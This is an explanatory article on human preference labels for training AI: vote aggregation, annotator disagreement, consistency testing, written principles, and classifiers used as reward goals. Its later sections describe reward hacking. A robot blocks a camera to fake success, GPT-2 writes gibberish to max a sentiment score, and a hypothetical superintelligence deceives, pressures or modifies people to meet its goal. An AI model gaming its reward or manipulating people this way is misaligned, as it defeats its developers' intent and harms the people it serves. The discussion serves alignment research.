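Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these requirements. The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why adding answer C changed the order of A and B. Majority votes between pairs of options meet all three conditions, but they can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Arrow's proof covers only rules based on rankings. Rules based on ratings avoid the problem, but only if different people's numbers are comparable.

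### When there has to be one answer

Sometimes nobody needs to combine the labels. If A and B are two ways for a chatbot to answer a question, the chatbot could give each person the one they prefer. In the earlier example, the average benefit would then be 4.6, compared with 0.6 if everyone got A and 4 if everyone got B.

Adapting a model to each reader's values doesn't work for decisions that affect everyone at once. A comment on a Wikipedia talk page either stays up or comes down for all readers. Editors need to know in advance what they may write, and two people who write the same thing should get the same treatment. A single standard makes this possible and lets people argue about the rule in public. For these purposes, detailed guidelines may be better, even if some annotators disagree with them.

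Developers can keep disagreement in the training data and still produce a uniform decision. They can predict individual judgments and combine them at the end, using a rule that they publish and can change. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote but also records the dissenting opinions so that later judges can reconsider them. Similarly, a moderation system could predict the votes of 12 jurors, remove a comment, and report that five of them would have kept it.

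Developers can later change how they combine labels only if someone has kept the originals. HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models, at first included only average scores. Each annotator's ratings were released later, so researchers can now combine them in other ways.

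## What has labeling practice shown about asking people what they want?

Rules for combining labels only help if the labels record opinions that annotators actually hold. Researchers who build search systems have faced this problem since the 1950s. They test a system by asking people, called assessors, to judge whether each document it finds is relevant to a request. Relevance, like a preference between two chatbot answers, depends on what somebody wants.

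### Judging search results

The first recorded test of information retrieval systems ended because the two sides could not agree on which documents were relevant (Saracevic 2008, *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*). Two organizations with rival indexing systems searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests. One judged 2,200 documents relevant and the other 1,998, but these were often different documents. Each group then reviewed the other's choices and accepted some of them, yet they still agreed only 30.9% of the time. According to Saracevic, later researchers had a single judge decide what was relevant to each request. This ended the arguments, but the tests no longer showed how much people disagreed about relevance.

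Voorhees (1998) checked whether relying on one assessor per topic had distorted the results of TREC, a series of tests in which research teams search shared collections of documents. The person who wrote each topic judged which documents were relevant to it, and two more assessors independently judged a sample of up to 400 of the same documents. All three agreed on about 30% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant.

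Voorhees then ranked 33 search systems several times, using different assessors' judgments, and the rankings hardly changed. NIST reported an average Kendall's tau of 0.938, a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. This means that, on average, about 16 of the 528 pairs of systems changed order between two rankings.

NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* gives two reasons. Most topics have a core of documents that every assessor considers relevant, and search systems tend to rank these above the doubtful ones. Each system's score is also an average over many topics. Suppose one system is better than another by 2 points on average, but an assessor's quirks typically shift the gap on a single topic by 10 points in either direction. The worse system would score higher about 42% of the time on one topic, but about 8% of the time over 50 topics, if the quirks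 don't consistently favor one system.

The stability has limits. Voorhees notes in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a system's score changes with the assessor, so only comparisons between systems are meaningful. Saracevic adds that rankings can differ a lot on individual requests, and that they change when only highly relevant documents count.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight researchers relabel results for 43 short queries from a 2019 round of TREC. Nobody had written down what the original searchers wanted. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", one annotator rejected most texts that gave no travel details, while another accepted texts that merely placed the airport near Paris. Agreement on a four-grade scale was low (Fleiss' kappa between 0.17 and 0.28), but the rankings were again similar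 (tau of about 0.88 to 0.90).

Some newer systems, built on large language models or trained to imitate them, moved more than the others when the labels changed. The best systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80 on the main measure, and the human annotators' combined judgments, scored as if they had come from a search system, reached only 0.81. Parry and colleagues warn that a system scoring above 0.81 may just be fitting the original assessors' idea of relevance more closely.

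### Can preference data count on the same luck?

Preference data is also protected from disagreement between labelers when researchers only want to rank a few chatbots. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. On 2,885 of the comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these cases. Both groups' labels still ranked the six chatbots in the same order.

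Jha calculated how much of this was luck. Switching from experts to crowd workers moved each chatbot's win rate by about 2 percentage points, so chatbots with similar scores can easily swap ranks. The chance that at least one would change rank was 28% with six chatbots, 86% with ten and over 99.9% with twenty.

When two language models are nearly tied, very few votes can decide which ranks higher. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their influence, was enough to change which model came first. That is three votes in every 100,000. This is a worst case, and removing the same number at random would have much less effect. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses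 expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were harder to change.

A reward model has to score individual answers, including new ones, so it can't rely on an average over a whole test, as a ranking of six chatbots can. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreements over individual comparisons, but did not train any to test this. As with image labels, training averages out random mistakes but not consistent differences, such as those between crowd workers and experts, and the developer decides which of them to hire.

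### Quality control and the right answer

Labeling projects have several ways to catch bad labels, and each depends on some idea of what a good label is. Written guidelines rely on somebody being able to set the standard in advance. A TREC assessor who writes a topic is well placed to do this because they know what they are looking for. A company that writes guidelines for judging chatbot answers instead chooses a standard for other people to apply.

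Even a clear description of what a searcher wants leaves room for interpretation. Parry and colleagues gave annotators fixed descriptions for three queries, and the annotators still disagreed more about the hardest query than about the other two.

Another tool is the test question, an item whose answer the researchers already know. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) explain in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* that a worker who gets these wrong has probably made similar mistakes elsewhere. Test questions work well for labeling an obvious picture of a cat, but a question about someone's preferences has no obvious correct answer to check against.

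*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early OpenAI project in which people often disagreed about which text was best. The researchers gave a labeling company written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. A labeler who failed a test question written by one researcher might have passed if another had written it.

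Adjudication means settling disagreements through discussion or by asking an expert. It assumes that there is a better answer and that the process will find it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons between summaries and about 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some may have changed their answers because a colleague pointed out a factual error, while others may simply have given in. Asking them again separately a few weeks later would help to show who had been persuaded.

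Testing people with repeated items requires the weakest assumption, that they should usually give the same answer to the same question. Scholer and colleagues did this with TREC's collections, where assessors had unknowingly judged many duplicate documents. Among pairs with at least one copy judged relevant, 15% to 24% received inconsistent labels, depending on the collection and the scale. The inconsistent copies were usually further apart in the assessor's queue. In one collection, they were 457 documents apart on average, compared with 207 for consistent ones, so assessors' standards may drift as they work.

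Preferences can be even less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had originally called one answer only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then tested their models only on comparisons where people had called one answer "much better".

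Consistency is an imperfect sign of a correct answer, because people can repeat a mistake or change their answer after learning something new. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, recommends regular audits to catch drift in annotators' labels and fact-checking to catch answers that are fluent but false. It also notes that some tasks have no single correct preference. One reader may want a detailed answer that another finds too long, and an audit can't establish which preference is correct.

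### Whose priorities do the labels follow?

The client who pays for the labels can change a sincere annotator's answers by changing the instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes requests for which being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. While collecting training data, OpenAI had labelers put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

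Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and one answer helps while the other refuses. A conscientious labeler could choose the helpful answer during training and the refusal during evaluation without changing their mind, because OpenAI's priorities differed between the two stages. The choices would show that the labeler understood those priorities, but not what the labeler wants a chatbot to do.

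OpenAI also influenced the labels by screening applicants, training the people it hired, writing detailed instructions for each task and answering questions in a shared chat room. These are sensible ways to get consistent work, but they make it harder to describe the labels as a record of what the labelers, or people in general, value.

The labels reflect the labelers' own judgment as well as the client's values, because no set of instructions covers every case and labelers have to fill the gaps.

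### How often do annotators agree on preferences?

Published agreement rates have stayed well below 100% since the first of these projects. In a more recent example, *TaP* (2025), people and language models labeled a sample of 300 prompts with two answers each.

| Source | Who made the comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers choosing among four texts | About 60% |
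| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Hired labelers | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who did not | 77.3% |
| *TaP* | People | Almost 80% |
| Jha | Pairs of experts using a five-point scale | 49.9% |

The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show a trend. Agreement is less likely when annotators choose among four options instead of two, when they can also call a comparison a tie, or when more of them have to agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each chatbot response, and all five agreed on only about 25% of them.

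The same agreement rate can arise in very different situations. Two annotators might agree on 73% of choices between two answers because one answer is always better and each annotator independently picks it 84% of the time. They might also agree that often because they share a firm opinion about 46% of the comparisons and each toss a coin for the other 54%. Adding annotators would reveal the better answer in the first case, but in the second, more than half of the comparisons would involve no preference at all.

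High agreement doesn't prove that a preference exists either. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. The models may have been applying the standard more carefully, but models trained on similar text could also share habits.

### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have known for decades that respondents will answer questions they have no opinion about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to chatbot training. They argue that developers put a lot of effort into combining preferences before checking whether annotators have any.

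One of their main sources is the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. In 1964 he reported that on some issues the answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to be choosing at random. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and fewer do so when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

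In other cases, people have relevant opinions but work out their answer on the spot. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the information is the same. They may also choose option A over option B but give B the higher score when asked to rate each one. Both answers reflect things the person cares about, and the question affects which of those things come to mind.

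Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds and recommend treating each differently. The last two columns of the table come from their study of PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations that participants rated.

| Kind of answer | What it contains | What to do with it | Cases in PRISM | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Remove it or give it less weight | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" rated 10, 50 and 100 |
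| Constructed preference | A preference that depends on the situation | Ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | A result of confusion or a badly designed task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real opinion, which may still be unsettled | Train on it, and allow for differences between people | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

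These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected them because, in each, one person had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart, which leaves out everyone who was consistent. The sorting also depended on the researchers' view that a greeting is too trivial for anyone to have a real preference about, so they classed all the inconsistent ratings of generic content as non-attitudes. That is plausible for "Hi there!", but a rating may also depend on what else is on the screen, since a plain greeting looks dull beside a livelier one.

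### Testing preferences for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests that don't require knowing the right answer:

- Ask the same question at different times.
- Ask it in different words.
- Change the order of the options.
- Ask several questions that involve the same value, and see whether the answers fit together.

The tests can miss differences in how annotators understand a word. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could pass every test because each applies their own meaning consistently. Researchers would have to interview annotators or compare patterns of answers between groups to discover the difference.

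Existing datasets rarely repeat questions, so the researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

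They also calculated each person's rate of inconsistency, and the median was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM median is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9% unless people with many similar pairs were much more consistent. Someone with only one or two such pairs can easily have a rate of 50% or 100%, so the overall rate is probably the better guide.

Similar prompts also don't always deserve similar scores. PluriHarms therefore examines the seven pairs of prompts behind those 673 observations and judges that three pairs say the same thing in different words. On these three, people's ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, and 7.9% of the ratings put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

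The most extreme case involved two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference that depended on the wording. But one request mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other used more technical language about maximizing power. Someone who knows little about reactors could oppose sabotage and still not recognize it in the technical version. The difference in ratings would then reflect a gap in knowledge, and explaining the request would help more than asking about the person's values.

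### Removing the inconsistent annotators

In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent annotators made a large difference to the average harm rating, which would be unlikely if inconsistency were random. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Among all annotators, inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with average harm rating. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts.

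This shows that a routine quality-control decision can change a dataset's harm ratings, but it doesn't show that the new ratings are better. Several explanations fit the result. Inconsistent people may be careless about danger. Or they may be answering partly at random, which would pull their averages toward the middle of the scale and make them look lenient if most of the prompts are fairly harmful. Or people who rate nearly everything very harmful may be consistent because their scores have little room to vary. Someone who rates every prompt 95 passes the tests perfectly but provides no information about which prompts are worse.

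Like other strict filtering, dropping inconsistent people may also remove some who are sincerely lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this filtering improves reward models.

The researchers looked for simpler ways to identify inconsistent people. Demographics, political views, psychological traits and behavior explained little or none of the variation. Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency either, since it persisted among people who passed attention checks. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem just by hiring a certain kind of annotator. Repeating every item for everyone would be expensive, so the researchers suggest repeating a small subset.

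### Can an unstable choice reveal a weak preference?

Someone who picks answer A three times out of four isn't entirely consistent but evidently leans toward A. The formula behind reward models represents this as a modest difference in reward. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many constructed preferences can be treated this way and that training on them can be reasonable.

The comparisons repeated after three days fit this reading. If people chose the answer they liked slightly more 71% of the time on each occasion, they would give the same answer twice in about 59% of cases, which matches the observed rate. With only 29 comparisons, though, pure guessing is still a realistic explanation.

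The reply even covers some non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion. Suppose 80% of people with an opinion prefer A, and 30% of all annotators have no opinion and guess at random. A then gets 71% of the votes. The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still has the higher reward.

A majority vote can pick the wrong answer when people without an opinion all lean the same way. Suppose 30% of people have no opinion and always pick the longer answer, B, while 65% of the rest prefer A. A then gets 45.5% of the votes and loses. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to favor length, even though no one in this example has a considered preference for longer answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also distinguish symmetric from one-sided inconsistencies, and they consider the lenient lean in PluriHarms a sign that real inconsistencies aren't symmetric.

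Developers can check for such a bias without knowing anyone's true preference. They can swap the order of the answers, or compare a long and a short version with the same content, and see whether the votes follow position or length. If the votes split evenly whichever answer comes first, guessing mostly wastes money. If they follow the position on the screen, a model trained on them will learn something false about what people want.

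### Asking annotators to explain their standpoint

Researchers can ask people to think harder about their answers as they give them, instead of filtering the answers afterward. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call reflexive annotating. They asked 30 crowd workers to describe their social identities and then judge how fair short texts were. For each text, the workers marked the words that had influenced them, said which parts of their background felt relevant and briefly explained the connection. Five also gave hour-long interviews.

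Most datasets that describe their annotators attach the same age, gender and nationality to everything a person labels. Arzberger and colleagues found that different parts of people's identities mattered to them depending on the text. A worker's experience of disability, for instance, could be central to one judgment and irrelevant to the next. Some workers also tried to imagine how other people would see a situation, or admitted that they didn't know enough about it.

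The exercise encouraged people to think more slowly, and it led some to change their views. They may have found out what they really thought, or the questions may have helped to construct a new preference, perhaps one that gave more weight to identity because it came up repeatedly in the task. Arzberger and colleagues set out to study people's reasoning in depth, and their design can't distinguish between these possibilities. Giving the same texts to the same people a month later, with and without the questions, would show whether reflection makes answers more stable.

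The method is also slow. Workers spent 32 minutes on average and judged two texts each. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, that is about £2.40 per label, or £240,000 for 100,000 labels. Some workers found the reflection emotionally exposing, and a dataset that records such personal explanations would need careful protection. The method seems better suited to a small set of important or divisive cases than to an entire training set.

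### From labels to written principles

AI companies now also specify some of the behavior they want in published documents instead of through individual labels. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. In constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers according to written principles. Its choices can replace some of the human preference labels used to train a reward model.

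These documents closely resemble annotation guidelines. A company decides what counts as a good answer, writes it down and has an annotator apply it to particular cases. The main differences are that the annotator may be a language model and that the public can read the instructions. Critics can therefore object to a rule directly instead of guessing at it from thousands of labels. The company also doesn't have to rely on a crowd worker having a ready opinion about every unusual request.

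But a published principle is evidence of what the company has decided, which may differ from what its users want. Applying principles also takes judgment, because they can conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness did for InstructGPT's labelers, and words such as "harmful" need interpreting. If a language model interprets them, its understanding comes partly from human writing and earlier labels.

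Language models can fail consistency tests too. Jha asked three open-weight models to compare chatbot answers, then swapped the order of the answers. The models reversed their preference on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of the items. When only the format of the verdict changed, one model agreed with its earlier choice on just 47.2% of 500 items. These models were not applying a constitution, and stronger ones may be more consistent. Developers can at least check, because a model can answer the same question hundreds of times in different words without getting tired or remembering its earlier answers.

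## What happens when a trained classifier is used as a goal?

When people use a classifier to sort photographs or comments, they choose the inputs it judges. If they make its score another system's goal, that system selects the inputs and will search for those that score highest. Developers now use reward models this way, but the debate over whether this is safe began earlier, with a proposal for machines whose goal is human happiness.

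### A machine that wants people to be happy

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asked how people could stay safe around machines much more intelligent than themselves. He did not trust rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He wanted to give machines the right motives instead. People would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned ability into more complex machines as "innate emotional values", so that human happiness rewards those machines and unhappiness punishes them.

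The simple machines would be ordinary classifiers, and the plan uses what they learn as a goal. Hibbard immediately saw that a machine maximizing average happiness might let unhappy people die. If three people rate their lives 8, 8 and 2 out of 10, the death of the third raises the average from 6 to 8. He therefore warned against reducing values to a single number, and suggested that a machine should care for people as a mother does for her children, giving most attention to whoever needs it.

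### Molecular smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI safety organization, thought the plan would be fatal. In May 2003 he wrote to a mailing list that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine's goal. The machine would seem to work well until it became powerful enough to replace people with mannequins.

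In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent machine would learn what lies behind the signs of happiness, such as a loving family, enough food, freedom and friends. He gave the example of a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, but whose simple values grow into a rich set of values about her. He also wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

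A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard replaced the fixed recognizer of happiness with one that would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward. Another part of the machine would learn how to act, with the happiness that the recognizer detected as its reward. Hibbard also proposed counting people as maximally unhappy after their deaths, which removes the incentive to let unhappy people die.

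The best-known version of the dispute dates from 2006. Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 plan in a draft book chapter and asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In the email thread *Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard complained that this assumed a poor implementation. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, machines will recognize human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard also called the scenario contradictory, since the AI would be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

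Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way someone wants. A program can tell any two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but the pixels don't show which photograph counts as a good example. In the parable of the tank detector, a network learned to recognize cloudy days instead of tanks. If the programmers had wanted to detect cloudy days, a network that learned to find tanks from the same photographs would have seemed just as stupid.

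Hibbard answered that people largely agree on classifications, which is how they understand each other, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this consensus. Hardly anyone would classify a molecular smiley face as a human being. This is a good answer to the claim that the machine couldn't learn the right category, but it doesn't explain what would stop the machine from getting people's agreement in some way they would object to.

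### Do labels leave the concept open?

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Magical Categories* (2008), a blog post with three arguments. One is that many concepts can fit the same labeled examples. Suppose an AI learns from pictures of smiles, and from pictures of frowns, cats, boats and cars labeled as not smiles, and later encounters a molecular smiley face. Some concepts that fit all the labels include this object and others exclude it, and the pictures don't show which concept the programmers meant.

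Many different concepts can fit the same labels. Ten pixels, each black or white, can form 1,024 pictures. If people label 1,000 of them, each of the other 24 could be inside or outside the concept, so about 16.8 million concepts fit every label. Yudkowsky's example has 65,536 pixels.

The count is correct, but it applies equally to cats and handwritten digits, and classifiers recognize new examples of both very well. Every learning method favors some concepts over others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, so the question is whether learning methods favor the concepts people have in mind.

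Neural networks have succeeded more often since 2008 than Yudkowsky's post from that year would lead one to expect. He mocked the idea of creating a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, but neural networks now play chess very well. Readers who returned to the post years later also noted that a modern language model, when asked, says that making molecular smiley faces would not be good.

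That answer is weaker evidence about labels than it looks. The language model learned it from a huge amount of human writing, which probably includes this dispute, rather than from labeled smiles. Answering a question about one strange object is also easier than scoring every possible object so reliably that a powerful search can't find a mistake. Whether a model that understands values will act on them is a separate question.

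### Labels as pointers

A language model's head start also supports a more hopeful view of labels. Neural networks trained only to predict their data often represent a concept such as "tree" in a simple way, for example in the activity of a few artificial neurons. Many different networks do this, probably because the concept is so useful for prediction. If networks represent human values in a similarly simple way, labels only have to indicate which of a network's existing concepts people mean, rather than define those values from scratch. A modest number of imperfect labels might then be enough.

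The same reasoning also gives grounds for doubt, because a model may fit the data best by learning what annotators would call happy, as with the koala labels. More labels make this easier. Suppose annotators mistake a forced smile for happiness in 1% of pictures. A set of 100 labels will contain about one such mistake, which looks like a random error. A set of 100,000 will contain about 1,000, and a capable model can learn the pattern.

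The labels would therefore have to be good enough for a model to learn what real happiness is, but too few or too noisy for it to learn how annotators decide. That middle range may not exist, and if it does, collecting more labels could take a project outside it, even though more data usually helps. It would also be hard to know whether the approach had worked, because a model that had learned what merely looks good to people would do well on people's tests.

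### Cases nobody has labeled

Another argument in *Magical Categories* concerns moral questions that didn't exist when people made the labels. The example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal battle. If an AI learned to distinguish living people from dead ones using pictures from ancient Greece, it could not work out from them whether switching off Schiavo's life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in this case never affected the labels.

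This argument holds whichever concepts a learning method tends to learn, because the information isn't in the labels and even a perfect method couldn't extract it from them. But the information could come from elsewhere. A model trained on books about medical ethics has been exposed to most of the arguments about life support, including the ones on which people disagree.

When a question is new to everyone, there is no consensus to learn yet. Hibbard accepted that no AI could match every person's judgment in ambiguous cases. The 2004 revision helps because a machine that keeps learning from people can take in new considerations as they come up.

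The weakness of the revised plan is that corrections can come too late. Yudkowsky pointed out that a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they aren't smiles. Once it can make them, a few programmers' frowns count for little against the vast number of smiley faces it can produce. Continual learning therefore works only if the machine asks about a new kind of case before acting on it at a large scale.

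The AI also has to be unable to manufacture the answers. Yudkowsky predicted that the revised AI would mass-produce imitations of programmers saying, "Yes, that's happiness!" That prediction depends on the AI being as wrong about agreement as the original was about smiles, which Hibbard would deny. But even an AI that understood agreement perfectly could still get it by deceiving or pressuring real people.

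### A perfect smile detector

Yudkowsky's remaining argument supposes that the classifier accepts every human expression that Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. An AI that maximized smiles would behave well while it was weak, because it could only get them by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles, and the classifier would correctly label each one a smile.

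This shows that smiles are the wrong target, but Hibbard had never proposed smiles alone. The 2001 plan was about happiness, and by 2006 Hibbard was writing about "long-term life satisfaction". When Robin Lee Powell, also on the mailing list, suggested that the AI would leave people's pleasure centers switched on, Hibbard replied that most people wouldn't call that life satisfaction. Hibbard said they would look for love, meaningful work and good conversation, and the AI would learn to do the same.

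This reply deals with the wired smiles and the pleasure centers, but the AI could still change the people it is trying to satisfy. Hibbard eventually saw this as the plan's real error. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and noted that Dewey had described the general problem in *Learning What to Value*. Hibbard still rejected the claim about smiley faces, but considered it moot.

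If an AI changed people so that they wanted very little, they might be truly satisfied. A perfect classifier of satisfaction would then give them a high score, so collecting better labels of satisfied people would not prevent this. The goal would also have to specify what the AI may do to people to satisfy them.

### Success classifiers for robots

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to train robots without writing a reward function for every task. The user supplies examples of the desired result, such as pictures of a finished task, and a classifier learns from them to recognize success. The robot's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to success. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and 0.01 gives −4.61.

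Fu and colleagues warn that a robot can learn to exploit such a classifier, just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. They give the example of a vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt, which could keep dumping the same dirt and picking it up again. With a classifier, a robot meant to put a mug on a coaster might instead move its arm in front of the camera. The classifier was not trained on pictures like that and could wrongly label one a success.

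Their solution is to keep retraining the classifier while the robot learns:

1. The robot attempts the task.
2. The classifier trains to distinguish the user's examples from the situations the robot has just reached.
3. The robot trains with the updated classifier as its reward, and the process repeats.

If blocking the camera earns a high score, pictures of the blocked view soon join the counterexamples without anyone having to label them, and their score falls. But the robot's real successes become counterexamples too, so the classifier's formula accounts for how likely the robot was to choose each action.

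*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes a method that collects more labels from the user as the robot practices. The program selects some of the situations the robot has reached, and the user says whether each one is a success. The user doesn't have to anticipate every failure, and can correct the classifier when the robot finds a way to exploit it.

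This resembles Hibbard's plan for continual learning, but under much easier conditions. The robot can't deceive or change its user, a wrongly rewarded attempt usually does little damage, and a person can see at a glance whether a mug is on a coaster.

### Sentiment as a reward

Language models brought the problem closer to human values, since good writing is harder for people to judge than the position of a mug. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI's researchers rewarded the language model GPT-2 using a sentiment classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. GPT-2 received the beginning of a passage from a book and wrote a short continuation, and its reward was the classifier's log odds that the text was positive.

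Log odds have no upper limit. A text that the classifier rates 90% likely to be positive gets a reward of 2.2, one at 99% gets 4.6, and one at 99.9% gets 6.9. The language model can therefore always increase its reward by making its text more extreme, even when any reader would already call it positive.

Without further restrictions, the training produced nonsense. One continuation begins "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier had learned from real reviews, so nothing had taught it to give gibberish a low score. To prevent this, the researchers changed the reward to

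R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here r is the classifier's reward, π is the probability the model being trained gives to a continuation, and ρ is the probability the original model gave it. If training makes a continuation 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original model and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.69. On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the text close to ordinary prose, where the classifier's judgments are more reliable.

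The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2 on 5,000 human comparisons, in which people picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. Labelers preferred this version's writing to that of the version trained with the review classifier 77% of the time. The classifier had learned how satisfied customers write, which is not quite what makes a story cheerful.

The version trained on people's comparisons also produced recurring patterns. The paper shows three randomly chosen continuations of a passage in which three characters approach a policeman at a counter, and somebody smiles in all three. This is harmless in a story, and it is what the labelers asked for, but it resembles what Yudkowsky predicted.

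A programming mistake that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty had a worse result. The model kept writing fluent text but was trained toward the lowest possible score. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished. The labels were as informative as before, but the program used them to find what people disliked most.

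### When people reward the wrong thing

The same project shows that asking people about new cases isn't always enough. For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, the researchers kept collecting comparisons as the model improved and regularly retrained the reward model on them. The resulting model mostly copied whole sentences, doing so 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts.

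Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. But they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summaries for 60% of the articles and 55% of the posts.

Rewarding copying made sense because the instructions penalized false statements, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the trained model accurate, compared with six of 30 from the original language model. But they suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, the reward model correctly learned a standard that its developers did not want.

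New labels help the robots because the user knows what success looks like. But if labelers use a shortcut, new labels reinforce it. The researchers also relied on labelers from the same company for their final evaluation, and warned that good results there show only that the model fits those people's judgments.

### Why ordinary accuracy isn't enough

A reward model can do well on every ordinary test and still fail as a goal. Suppose it wrongly gives its highest score to one answer in 1,000. If developers check 500 random answers, they have a 61% chance of seeing none of these mistakes. But a system that searches through 5,000 answers for the highest score has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The search selects for high scores whether or not they are deserved.

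*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the original model produces it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

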